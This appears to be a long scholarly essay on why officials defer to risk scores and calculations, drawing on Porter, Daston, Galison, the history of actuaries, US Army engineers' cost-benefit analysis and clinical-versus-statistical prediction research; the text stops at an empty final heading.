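# How trust in numbers shapes human oversight of automated decisions

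## How numbers and rules came to stand for impartiality

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person can check, change or stop what a computer has decided or recommended. In a typical case, an American judge must decide whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail until trial. The judge sees a risk score, a number or grade that a computer has calculated from other people's records. It estimates how likely the person is to commit a new crime or miss the court date. The law leaves the decision with the judge, who may depart from the score. Welfare caseworkers, recruiters and staff who review automated decisions are often in the same position.

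The judge in this scene has discretion, the freedom in law and in practice to choose between outcomes. A judge may have that freedom in law but lack the time to use it. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Deference means following an output because of where it comes from, without considering whether it is right in that case. A judge who reads the file, finds the score sound and follows it has not deferred, although the court record looks the same either way. Contestation is the arrested person's challenge to the decision, its data or the method behind it.

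People with the power to make a decision sometimes defer to a number instead. To explain this, psychologists point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Historians of science offer another explanation: long before computers, officials had reasons to make their decisions look like calculations.

### Calculation under suspicion

*Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, argues that calculation by fixed rules helps officials answer suspicions of favouritism. Its main cases are British actuaries, French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers. When a decision leaves somebody worse off and outsiders suspect bias, some officials can rely on their personal standing. The French social researcher Frédéric Le Play thought in 1885 that a hereditary aristocracy hardly needed statistics, because its members grew up learning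 to govern. Officials without such standing can point to a calculation instead, since any other competent person who applied the same rules should have reached the same result. They have still made a decision, but can present it as the outcome of the rules. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018), an ethnography of a corporate data team, quotes Porter's description of this kind of quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

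This argument does not depend on the calculation being better than the official's judgment. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, gives the example of income tax. Nobody has discovered a formula for a just tax bill. A state could appoint experts to tell each citizen what to pay, and Porter grants that they might do a better job than the rules. But taxpayers would soon suspect the experts of being arbitrary, so the authorities write more rules instead, accountants look for loopholes, and the tax code grows.

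This implies that professions will rely on calculation when they are weak or exposed, and on expert judgment when they are secure. Expert judgment here means decisions based on trained experience, which others accept because they trust the expert. Porter similarly defines an elite as the people entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest. American accountants tried to join this elite and failed. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that accountancy is an art of interpretation. But regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. Auditors also risked lawsuits if they published a favourable opinion that proved wrong. The profession eventually set up its own standards board to keep a government agency from dictating everything.

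Porter describes a similar pattern among the sciences. Social and medical researchers adopted statistical tests as binding rules of inference before physicists did. Within psychology, educational testing and parapsychology were among the leaders, and parapsychologists' claims were so suspect that they needed any sign of objectivity they could find. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, draws attention to the opposite case, the high-energy physicists of the last chapter. They depend on highly disciplined technical work by lower-status staff, but among themselves they judge a result largely by what they know of the colleague who reports it.

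Porter thinks rules can protect people and are not only a disguise. In conversations with Adam Florin for the magazine *Triple Canopy*, he described a welfare system in which a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. These officials may well respond to the suffering of people near to them, but applicants whom others see as different fare worst, even when nobody means them harm. An impersonal rule protects these applicants. Porter thinks professional discretion can temper the rule, though he says it is hard for a public authority to balance impartiality and empathy.

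However, the thesis explains only why an institution adopts a calculation, not whether a given caseworker then defers to the result. Porter himself warns that rule-following is a matter of degree, since accountants conceal many judgments behind an appearance of routine computation. An official who cannot openly override a number may still influence what goes into it. Numbers also shift discretion from one group to another. School tests strengthened principals against teachers, and statistical drug trials strengthened regulators against doctors, so people further from the case gained power at the expense of those closer to it.

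### Objectivity without accuracy

Porter's accountants and engineers aimed for mechanical objectivity, which means reaching a result by following a fixed procedure so that personal judgment doesn't affect it. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces the rise of this ideal in the sciences through atlases, the picture books from which anatomists or botanists learned what a standard specimen looks like. In the 1740s the Leiden anatomist Bernhard Albinus had an artist draw a skeleton square by square through two grids, after checking the position of its bones against a thin living man. He then had the drawing improved wherever the skeleton fell short of perfection. Albinus saw no contradiction between the careful copying and the changes, because he believed his job was to show a perfect skeleton and long experience had taught him what one looked like.

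By the later nineteenth century, atlas makers had come to see that kind of correction as a temptation, and they turned to cameras and self-recording instruments because a machine had no will that could interfere. This sometimes made their images less accurate. Galison, in *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, recalls scientists who reproduced the yellow tinge at the edge of a microscope image although they knew it came from the lens. Anatomists gave up an artist's clear coloured drawing for a blurry black-and-white photograph from which medical students could learn little. They accepted a worse picture in order to show that they had not interfered with it.

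Numbers can also be impartial without being accurate. Daston (1995), in *The Moral Economy of Science*, defines accuracy as the fit between figures and some part of the world, and she treats impartiality as a judge's virtue, at most a precondition of truth. Her example of precision pursued ahead of accuracy is the English mathematician John Craig, who in 1699 calculated that the credibility of the New Testament would decay completely by the year 3150. She adds that people value impartiality more where accuracy seems out of reach. This bears on forecasts of what a particular person will do, which an official usually cannot check when making the decision.

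Scientists sometimes turned from fixed procedures back to judgment. According to Galison, from the 1930s trained observers classified the spectra of stars more accurately and consistently than any rule-following method could, and doctors read recordings of brain waves better than early automatic analysis did. Scientists responded by openly teaching judgment in courses. These cases show that researchers could value a fixed procedure highly and still drop it when it performed worse, though they don't show how well computers can now read such images.

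### Exceptions and common scales

A procedure that leaves no room for judgment needs what Daston, in *Rules* (2022), calls thin rules, which are written without regard to exceptions. Thick rules are written to anticipate exceptions and come with examples, caveats and provisos. In a medieval monastery, the abbot adjusted the general rule to the particular case, and, as a reviewer in the Sydney Review of Books explains, this discretion was part of the rule. Modern rule-makers have tended to see discretion as whim, which a good rule should minimize.

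Thin rules are attractive in practice because anybody, or even a machine, can follow them, as Daston explained to the journalist Ishan Desai-Geller in *What Are Rules For?*. Calculation was once hard intellectual work, and the astronomer Johannes Kepler complained about it endlessly. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony broke the computation of huge tables of logarithms into additions and subtractions, and recruited unemployed servants from aristocratic households to do them. The mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could do the work too. An office under suspicion has good reason to want tasks like these, because they don't depend on the standing of whoever performs them.

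Thin rules suit a stable world in which new cases resemble old ones, and their weakness shows when an unforeseen case arises. Daston sees the same limit in machine learning, where programmers train a system on large numbers of past examples. A more representative sample can correct some bias, but every example still comes from the past. She notes that even imperial administrators who brought rules from Victorian London to India soon had to adapt them to local circumstances.

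Before anyone can apply a thin rule to people, someone must make those people comparable. In a 1998 article, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens called this step commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on a common scale. A risk score, for example, converts an old arrest, a missed hearing and a defendant's age into points and adds them up. Espeland and Stevens stress that commensuration makes a mass of unlike information manageable and in doing so hides whatever does not fit the scale. Daston compares quantification to a sieve, because someone must filter out local knowledge before strangers can exchange figures. Mennicken and Salais point out in *The New Politics of Numbers* that the practice now extends in government from cost-benefit analyses to measurements of risk, ratings and rankings. An official who sees only the total score has very little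 information with which to challenge it.

### Algorithms as heirs

Galison uses the word "algorist" for someone who distrusts human judgment so much that they see it as a violation of objectivity. One of his examples is Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, who led a team that identified more than nine hundred risk factors for arrested people and built a tool on the nine most predictive. She argued that judges mean well but decide subjectively and are often wrong, though she still wanted them to temper the score with their own judgment. Galison sees in such arguments the hands-off ideal of the nineteenth century, and he objects that mechanical objectivity competes with other virtues and should sometimes give way to them. He recalls that after the Second World War, physicists recorded particle tracks on a film whose composition the manufacturers kept secret, so they could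 never be fully confident about what they were studying. A defendant facing a proprietary algorithm is worse off because years in prison are at stake.

Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, trace automated classification back to government bureaucracy. Bureaucrats with filing cabinets and programmers with machine learning both sort people into categories and act on the result. But they argue that people can now see less of how they are classified. Anybody with a map could recognise redlining, the American practice of marking off poor and mainly Black neighbourhoods as bad credit risks. A credit score is individual and abstract, and a lender's model may now use signals as faint as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. People who do not know how a lender has classified them can hardly dispute it or find others in the same position. Farrell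 and Fourcade also report that judges, journalists and police officers have resisted algorithms in their own work as irrelevant, inefficient or a threat to their status. Porter's thesis would lead us to expect this resistance from professions that still have standing to defend.

Older calculations could claim to be impartial partly because a second expert could repeat them and an opponent could attack their assumptions in public. A secret or very complex model still takes the official's personal judgment out of the result, but outsiders can no longer check what has replaced it, so the model has only part of that claim to impartiality.

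### Rival explanations of deference

Distrust is one possible reason for following a number. A simpler one is accuracy. Galison cites a 1996 review by two Minnesota psychologists in which formulas equalled or beat expert judgment in 128 of 136 studies. An official who knows a score's record may follow it for that reason, which is sensible. If accuracy explains the behaviour, people should follow accurate scores more than inaccurate ones and trust a score less after seeing it fail. They should also override scores mostly when they have information that the score doesn't include.

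Workload may also explain why officials accept scores without checking them. An official with a few minutes for each file may not have time to check. If workload is the cause, smaller caseloads should lead to more checking and more overrides, even if the score, the law and the public's level of suspicion stay the same.

The third rival explanation is personal risk. An official who overrides a score and turns out to be wrong takes the blame alone, whereas one who followed it can point to the score. If this is why officials defer, a judge who fears bad headlines should override a low score to detain someone more readily than a high score to release someone. Staff should also use their discretion more when their employer shields them from blame.

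Personal risk is the rival explanation hardest to separate from Porter's thesis, and his accountants, who feared lawsuits, fit both. If officials defer to a score because outsiders distrust their office as a whole, they should keep deferring even when their own jobs are safe, and officials in a high-standing office that uses the same score should defer less. If they defer purely out of fear for themselves, protecting them individually should be enough for them to use their own judgment again.

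Override rates alone are weak evidence of why staff follow a score, because a low rate could result from an excellent score, exhausted staff or frightened staff. A change in one condition while the rest stay roughly the same is more informative, as when a court makes a binding guideline advisory, or when a score becomes inaccurate and staff keep following it. But institutions seldom change one thing at a time, and the explanations can all be true of the same office.

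### Five questions for every case

Courts, welfare agencies and employers differ too much for a comparison of their software to explain who deferred to its numbers and who did not. Five questions about the arrangements under which people used the numbers make the cases comparable.

1. **May the person depart from the number, and at what cost?** A legal power to override is worth less if using it requires a supervisor's signature or invites a reprimand.
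2. **Does the person have time, and information apart from the number?** Without both, an official can disagree only by guessing.
3. **Must anyone give reasons?** If only overrides need a written justification, following the score becomes the cheaper course. A duty to explain every decision removes that advantage.
4. **Who has to prove the number right or wrong?** The answer matters most where the agency or its supplier holds the records and the affected person cannot inspect them.
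5. **Does a successful objection change the system or only the one decision?** An agency that corrects a single file may leave the same error in thousands of others, whose owners never learned that there was anything to object to.

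## British actuaries, French engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers

Porter's claim that distrust pushes officials towards fixed rules rests mainly on three groups who calculated for a living. British life-insurance actuaries persuaded Parliament in 1853 that no formula could do their job. French state engineers calculated constantly but kept the final decision among themselves. US Army engineers once had similar freedom, but by the 1960s they worked from a common federal rulebook.

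### The actuaries and the 1853 committee

A life insurer collects premiums for decades before it pays out. In his 1854 article *On the First Parliamentary Committee on Insurance*, Hendriks explained why this makes a company hard to judge. A customer's risk of dying rises with age, but the yearly premium usually stays the same, so the company must keep part of the early payments for later, sometimes for eighty years if the customer is young. To judge whether the company is sound, one must therefore estimate how long its customers will live and what interest its investments will earn.

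Parliament first tried publicity, through an Act of 1844 that made new companies register and file a yearly balance sheet. In 1853 the MP James Wilson told the Commons that both safeguards had failed (Hansard, *Assurance Associations*). Promoters had registered companies with untraceable subscribers, and many balance sheets were so obscure that he thought no MP or actuary could tell a company's condition from them. Twenty-five offices had taken £462,032 in premiums in a year and spent £375,300 on management. Of 335 offices proposed since the Act, only 59 still existed. Wilson also complained that the Act had led the public to rely on these companies without good reason.

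The committee Wilson obtained wanted to know how a government could tell a sound company from an unsound one. Surfing Complexity, a blog that quotes Porter's account of the hearings, reports that experienced actuaries from reputable companies denied that any objective procedure could do this. They said that a sound company depended on judgment and discretion, and that a calculation imposed by the state might only produce "uniform errors". When the committee asked about the accuracy of financial reports, the actuary Samuel Ingall replied that the best security was character. Ten years earlier, Charles Ansell had told another committee he feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant mathematician fresh from university with no experience of the business.

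These answers suited the people who gave them, but they also described the work fairly. *A 'good, average man'*, a study of how insurers won customers, concludes that calculation played a necessary but limited part in the trade, and that early companies were slow to change their practices as the statistics improved. But outsiders had little means of testing the judgment that the actuaries asked them to trust. Reformers such as Thomas Rowe Edmonds wanted the data behind the mortality tables published, but met resistance.

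The committee's report of August 1853 left the actuaries' judgment largely alone. For new companies it proposed a minimum of £10,000 in paid-up capital, invested in government securities. Anyone can check that sum, but it is a poor guide to whether premiums will cover future claims. Hendriks, actuary to the Globe, an old company, objected that an office insuring £100,000 and one insuring £10 million would need the same £10,000, and he suggested a sliding scale. By his own estimate, older offices with shareholders averaged more than £100,000 of paid-up capital, and newer ones less than £10,000. He did not object to a numerical requirement in law, which would have fallen mainly on his competitors.

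Their organisation and the companies' record both protected the actuaries. *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, a notice in the journal of the Institute of Actuaries, observed with satisfaction that the committee's recommendations closely matched resolutions the Institute had passed in April. According to The Spectator's *The Third Period of Assurance*, the committee had expected to find general unsoundness but found the reverse, and no company had yet failed to pay a lawful policy. Porter's explanation is that the actuaries' standing kept the formula away, but Parliament may simply have seen less need for one once it learned that most companies were solvent.

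### The engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées

The Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, the French state's civil engineering service, planned roads, bridges and canals, and later helped decide where railways should go. Its engineers came from the École Polytechnique, where they had trained heavily in mathematics. *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*, Livingstone's review of Porter's book, mentions their disputes over how to estimate the freight and passengers a road would carry and which style of mathematics to use.

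One of them, Jules Dupuit, published a method in 1844 for measuring what a public work is worth to its users. Suppose a canal cuts the cost of moving a load from ten francs to four. A merchant who was already shipping at ten francs gains six francs per load. A merchant who ships only because the price has fallen gains less than six, because he was unwilling to pay ten. An engineer who counts a gain of six francs for every load will therefore overstate the canal's value. The correct figure depends on what each user would have paid, which account books don't record.

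According to Porter, the French engineers could accept that uncertainty because they settled such questions among themselves. They had trained together, they reviewed one another's projects, and few critics could match their technical education. They used numbers to inform decisions without publicly committing to one formula. The engineers were a strong profession that chose to quantify, so Porter's thesis about weak professions has to concern binding rules that outsiders can check, rather than calculation in general.

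Readers disagree about how secure the French engineers were. Surfing Complexity groups them with the Americans, as experts under too much political pressure for others simply to defer to them. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by a campaign group, argues that politicians and other agencies could challenge the American experts more easily than those in France or Britain. That difference, if it existed, may have come from the number of agencies involved rather than from prestige. France had one corps for this work, whereas several American agencies competed for the same rivers, and each employed people who could find the flaws in another agency's figures.

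### The Corps of Engineers and the law of 1936

The US Army Corps of Engineers plans and builds navigation and flood works for the federal government. Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* says that early in the twentieth century others usually accepted the Corps' numbers on its authority alone, so it had little reason to standardise them. In 1927 Congress ordered the Corps to study the country's major river basins. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) notes that the Corps quantified some benefits and costs in these studies to impose discipline on its growing programmes.

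The legal test came nine years later in U.S. Congress' *Flood Control Act, 1936* (1936), which allowed federal flood-control works where the benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" were greater than the expected costs, and where people's lives and social security were otherwise at risk. This wording let planners count gains to anyone, but it did not specify which gains to count, over how many years, or how to weigh distant gains against money spent now.

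Porter described the Act as an attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits", by which he meant voting for works in members' own districts. Jenkins and Gray (2025), in a political history of the flood control laws, treat it as the culmination of decades of effort by people who wanted more federal intervention. The two accounts are compatible, because the Act both imposed the test and authorised a massive new building programme.

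From about 1940, utility companies and railways attacked the Corps's figures. Both had money at stake because federal dams could produce electricity and better waterways took freight from the railways. Porter thinks conflict with other agencies mattered even more, especially with the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation works in the West. In the oral history *Water Resources People and Issues*, Schad recalled representing the Bureau in the fight over the Pine Flat dam in California. The Bureau called the dam an irrigation project, which meant local people would have to repay part of the cost, while the Corps called it flood control, which was cheaper for local people. President Roosevelt sided with the Bureau, but the Corps went to Congress and won.

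In 1946 the agencies appointed a subcommittee to agree on common principles. Its report, the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), became known as the Green Book. The subcommittee found that the agencies differed over what to count as a benefit, how to measure it, and how fully to count costs.

Schad, who sat in on many of the meetings, recalled that the Bureau wanted to count the whole income from irrigated crops, while the Corps wanted to subtract the farmers' expenses, which would have left very few irrigation projects worth building. Yet in its own flood-control projects, the Corps counted the gross value of crops that a flood would destroy. It also wanted to count visitors' spending on boating, fishing and travel as a benefit of a reservoir.

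Schad remembered that the Corps usually won these arguments, but the Green Book rejected its method of valuing recreation by spending, because spending is a gross figure. It also criticised another method then in use, which set recreation benefits at twice the cost of the facilities. Under that method, even a boat ramp that nobody used would be credited with benefits worth twice its cost. The subcommittee recommended an informed estimate of what the facilities were worth to their users, taking into account what those users would be willing to pay.

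According to Hufschmidt's *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, no agency formally adopted the Green Book. On 31 December 1952 the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed projects for the president, issued its own stricter rules in Circular A-47. These severely restricted "secondary" benefits, such as the local business that an irrigation project stimulates, and limited the calculation to fifty years. The federal water agencies did not all agree to use one set of standards until 1962. University economists took a serious interest mainly after 1950, and the subcommittee had consulted none of them. This supports the view in Porter's *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (2007) that engineers practised this kind of analysis before economists joined in.

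### An invented dam

A small invented example shows how much room the rules left. A dam costs $100 million today and prevents $6 million of flood damage at the end of each year for fifty years. Planners value a future dollar at less than a present one, and the discount rate sets how much less. If the yearly benefit is B, the discount rate r and the number of years n, the benefits are worth today:

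B × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

The benefit-cost ratio is this amount divided by the cost, and a project passes if the ratio is above 1. The first row of the table uses 3.25 percent, the discount rate for federal water planning in fiscal year 2026 according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026).

| Discount rate | Yearly benefit | Value today | Ratio | Verdict |
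|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25% | $6 million | $147 million | 1.47 | Build |
| 7% | $6 million | $83 million | 0.83 | Do not build |
| 7%, with recreation added | $8 million | $110 million | 1.10 | Build |

The verdict changes at a rate of about 5.6 percent. At 7 percent the dam fails the cost-benefit test, but it passes if somebody estimates that boating and fishing are worth another $2 million a year. The arithmetic is correct in all three rows, so an auditor who checked only the sums would approve each of them.

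Real projects show the same effect. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* examined a plan for floodwalls and a levee at Cedar Rapids, Iowa. The plan's benefit-cost ratio was 1.2 at the planning rate of 4.125 percent and 0.69 at 7 percent. The ratio for a New Jersey beach project, with costs spread over fifty years, fell only from 2.3 to 1.9. At that time the Corps used the planning rate when it recommended projects to Congress, while the executive branch used 7 percent to choose projects for its budget request and largely left out those with a ratio below 2.5. A project could therefore be authorised by Congress at the planning rate and then wait years for money because its ratio at 7 percent was too low.

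### Restraint or decoration

The best evidence that the rules affected decisions is how hard the agencies fought over them. After 1950 Schad served on a panel that tried to agree on how to value waterways. One proposal was to compare a new waterway with the cost of the alternatives instead of with railway freight rates. The Corps's representative could not accept it, Schad said, because it would have removed the economic case for the Arkansas River navigation project. If he had given way, the Corps would have replaced him the following week. Personal risk, one of the rival explanations of deference, affected the choice of method here, long before anyone had a benefit-cost ratio to follow or override.

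Accounts of Circular A-47 differ. Hufschmidt writes that water agencies and their supporters in Congress regarded it as a severe restraint, and that it was one throughout the Eisenhower years. Schad remembered a Senate hearing at which Eisenhower's officials disowned it and former Truman staff said that they had never seen it before it came out. Senator Allen Ellender remarked that Louisiana law defined eight kinds of bastard and that this seemed to be a ninth. Budget staff could still use the circular when they reviewed projects, but they could expect little political support when a powerful senator objected.

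There is also good evidence that the numbers served as decoration for decisions already made. Schad himself said that the Corps's definitions of benefits let it justify almost any flood protection it wanted. Slides published by the National Academies quote the view that sound benefit and cost figures have little influence on public choices except when they legitimise positions participants already hold. According to an article from the Cato Institute, benefit-cost analysis failed to end a long dispute over flood control in Washington state's Chehalis Basin and even added to the deadlock.

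The rules probably restrained the Corps slightly. They made a weak project harder to defend and gave its opponents something definite to attack, but a determined sponsor could still influence the inputs. This evidence may understate the effect, since a project that engineers dropped early because the figures looked hopeless would have caused no public fight. A U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2022) report concludes that benefit-cost analysis has driven the choice of projects since the 1980s and has contributed to undervaluing their environmental and social benefits. Converting benefits into money had this effect because a wetland is much harder to price than a flooded warehouse.

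### Objections to Porter's account

Hufschmidt's history suggests that officials adopted cost-benefit analysis because they needed a way to choose among public works. New Deal planners had a huge number of projects to consider, and the usual financial tests did not suit a reservoir or a highway that earned no profit. In 1935 the economist John Maurice Clark wrote a report for the National Planning Board that discussed most of the basic concepts, including what people would be willing to pay. This need explains why planners wanted some test in the 1930s, but Porter better explains why the agencies spent the next twenty-five years trying to make their tests identical.

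"Weak" is also a poor description of the Corps, which had enough friends in Congress to defeat a president. By 1940, however, it could no longer get its figures accepted without argument. An older case supports this version of the thesis. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020), drawing on the historian William Deringer, describes how English and Scottish negotiators in 1706 settled on a payment of £398,085 and 10 shillings to compensate Scotland for higher future taxes. The two sides were rivals, but they calculated the sum by discounting at compound interest, so neither had to take it on trust.

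Jerome Ravetz raised a different difficulty in his review for Issues in Science and Technology. In environmental risk assessment, experts argue publicly about the values and assumptions behind their numbers, and he thought admitting them made the field stronger. If he was right, an institution under suspicion could be open about its judgment instead of hiding it inside a rule.

### Insurers who defended their rates as actuarial

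The later history of insurance is harder to reconcile with Porter's thesis, because a powerful industry chose to rely on numbers. In 1881, as Ochigame recounts, American life insurers began to charge Black customers more than white ones, citing differences in average mortality. Julius Chappelle, a Black member of the Massachusetts legislature, proposed a bill in 1884 to forbid this. His opponents cited mortality statistics. Chappelle and his allies replied that these figures described the past, and that Black Americans' prospects could improve. The bill passed, and five other states later adopted similar laws.

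In the 1970s civil rights and feminist activists again argued that pricing insurance by group was discriminatory. The industry answered with a campaign for "actuarial fairness", the principle that each person should pay for their own risk. It presented the classification of risks as objective calculation and the question of fairness as too technical for activists. By the early 1980s the industry had used this strategy to defeat attempts to pass a federal law requiring equal rates for men and women. Fair, Isaac & Company, which sold credit scorecards, used similar arguments in the 1970s against a proposal to ban them, and helped establish statistical scoring as a way for lenders to show that they complied with anti-discrimination law.

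In 1853, British actuaries told Parliament that their work depended too much on judgment to be regulated by formula. Their American successors defended the same kind of work against charges of discrimination by saying it was objective. Insurers used both arguments to resist lawmakers' interference in their pricing and accounts, so a profession's attitude to numbers may depend on what its critics demand as well as on how much they trust the profession.

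Actuarial fairness also conflates a factual question with a political one. An expert can check whether a mortality table correctly shows that one group dies earlier on average than another, but more accurate figures cannot settle whether insurers should be free to charge individuals according to that average. Chappelle won without disproving the insurers' statistics because he persuaded legislators to decide that political question themselves.

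## Formulas against experts: who predicts better and who gets followed

The actuaries of 1853 told Parliament that no formula could do their job. In the twentieth century, researchers began to test such claims by giving experts and formulas the same cases and comparing their forecasts with what happened. The formulas usually predicted as well as the experts or better. This record is the best argument that an official who follows a score is acting sensibly. But experiments show that accuracy only partly explains whether people follow a formula or an expert.

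### The Illinois parole table

In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, explains how Burgess turned their records into a risk score. Burgess sorted the men into categories on each of 21 items, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man earned one point for each item on which the members of his category had broken parole less often than parolees in general. Burgess then added up each man's points and calculated how many men at each level had broken parole. His table for 1,000 of them follows.

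| Points | Men | Minor violations | Major violations | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | – | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 7.0% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 13.6% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 19.3% | 14.8% | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 15.0% | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 23.4% | 43.7% | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 12.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

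The table separates the highest scorers from the lowest very well. About 4 of the 208 men with at least 14 points broke parole, compared with about 76 of the 110 men with 6 points or fewer.

It helps much less with everyone else. About 285 of the 1,000 men broke parole, so a person who predicted success for all of them would be wrong 285 times. A person using the table would predict failure only for men with six points or fewer, where the violation rate is above half. That person would be wrong about the 34 men in this group who succeeded and the 209 violators with higher scores, or 243 men in all. The table removes about 15 percent of the errors. Schuessler reports that two sociologists applied the same measure to 22 published tables in 1949 and found an average reduction of 16 percent. The measure understates how useful a table is to a parole board that only wants to know whom to release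 first, but it shows how much uncertainty can remain even with a respectable score.

Illinois began using such tables in 1933. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) told prison officials that the average citizen was hostile to parole, partly because newspapers reported every failure and no successes. The only answer he knew to a dramatic case was "the appeal to statistics". This is a very good example of Porter's point that officials turn to calculation when they are under suspicion, although Burgess also believed that the tables worked. He warned the board against using them "too mechanically". Its members also had a psychiatrist's report and a hearing with the prisoner, and they considered hostility in the community.

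Burgess was pleased that parolees did better than the tables predicted. In more than 1,000 cases from one prison, the violation rate was 24.4 percent below expectation, which he partly credited to the board's choice of good risks and to better supervision. Later researchers saw this kind of gap as a defect in the tables. Michael Hakeem checked a 1938 Illinois table against men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found that it predicted too many violations. Lloyd Ohlin found the same among 8,013 parolees and worked out a way to update the table every year. Both interpretations may be right. But a board that relied on an outdated rate could keep a man in prison for a risk that had since fallen. His case would never be recorded as an error, because he had no chance to succeed on parole.

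In an early test of human judgment, Ferris Laune asked inmates in 1934 to judge the parole prospects of 150 fellow prisoners whom they knew. By 1950 Ohlin and a colleague could compare these hunches with the later behaviour of 110 of the men. The hunches predicted slightly less well than Burgess's point system, and neither was much better than predicting from the overall violation rate alone.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

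In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty comparisons of experts' predictions with those of formulas. He called a prediction clinical if a person combined the information in their head, and statistical if a fixed formula combined it. The formula could use impressions, such as an interviewer's rating of a patient, as long as somebody recorded them in a standard form. Meehl was therefore asking who should combine the information, and he left people an important role in gathering it. He found hardly any study in which the clinician clearly predicted better. A review of his work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), credits him with making this a central question of applied psychology and with analysing clinicians' reasoning even-handedly.

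*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, analysed 136 studies from the much larger literature that had built up since then. Galison's count comes from these studies. On average the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, about half, the two did about equally well. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners' predictions and again found the statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

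These averages justify a fairly modest general preference for formulas. Many studies found formulas and experts about equally accurate, and in such cases an employer or agency might still choose the formula because it costs less than an expert's time. That lower cost gives a caseworker no reason to believe a particular score.

It is surprising that such crude formulas do so well. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, offered an explanation in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A linear model multiplies each fact about a person by a weight and adds up the results:

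score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here each x is a fact, such as a test result, and each w is its weight. A statistician would normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes showed that equal weights often work nearly as well, provided that the facts are on a comparable scale and a higher value of each predicts a higher outcome. One of his examples involved predicting how staff at the University of Oregon would later rate the graduate students it admitted. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of a few facts from the application had a correlation of 0.48.

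Dawes thought people are good at knowing which facts matter and bad at combining them. A committee may treat a test result as decisive in one file and barely notice the same result in the next, while a formula gives it the same weight every time. Parole researchers had already seen that the exact weights hardly matter. Schuessler notes that when George Vold scored 1,192 Minnesota cases with and without special weights, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92. Ohlin later cut Burgess's list from 21 items to 12 without losing any predictive efficiency.

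This finding weakens a common defence of secret or complicated scores, that they predict better. If adding up a dozen points works about as well, an agency can use a method that the affected person can check by hand. The formula predicted better than the experts but was still wrong about many students. Its correlation of 0.48 with their later ratings accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in those ratings.

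### The broken leg

Meehl recognised that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would now expect him to stay home. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

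A broken leg is a good exception because anybody can verify it and its effect on a trip to the cinema is almost certain. By contrast, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, describes an insurer that charges the owner of a red sports car a high premium because other people with such cars have many accidents. The owner objects that he is an exceptionally skilled driver. He may be right, but the insurer cannot easily confirm it, and many worse drivers would say the same.

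Officials tend to treat claims like the driver's as broken legs. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones. They described a study in which a formula correctly classified 83 percent of patients who might have a progressive brain disorder. Experienced clinicians classified 58 percent correctly from the same data. When the clinicians also saw the formula's answer, they improved to 75 percent, but they would have done better by always accepting it.

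Experts override formulas for understandable reasons. Almost every file contains something unusual, and an unusual fact is easier to build a story around than a base rate. Experts also get poor feedback. A judge who detains someone with a low risk score never learns whether that person would have come back to court, so the judge can go on believing the override was right.

Real broken-leg cases do occur in administration, however. The same textbook chapter describes an automated assessment of sick people's home care needs. One question asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that a client had none because the client was an amputee. Anyone in the room could see that this answer defeated the purpose of the question, but the form had no place for the reason. The evidence on false exceptions supports asking officials to name the fact that justifies an override, but not taking away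 their power to act on such a fact.

### What a better forecast leaves undecided

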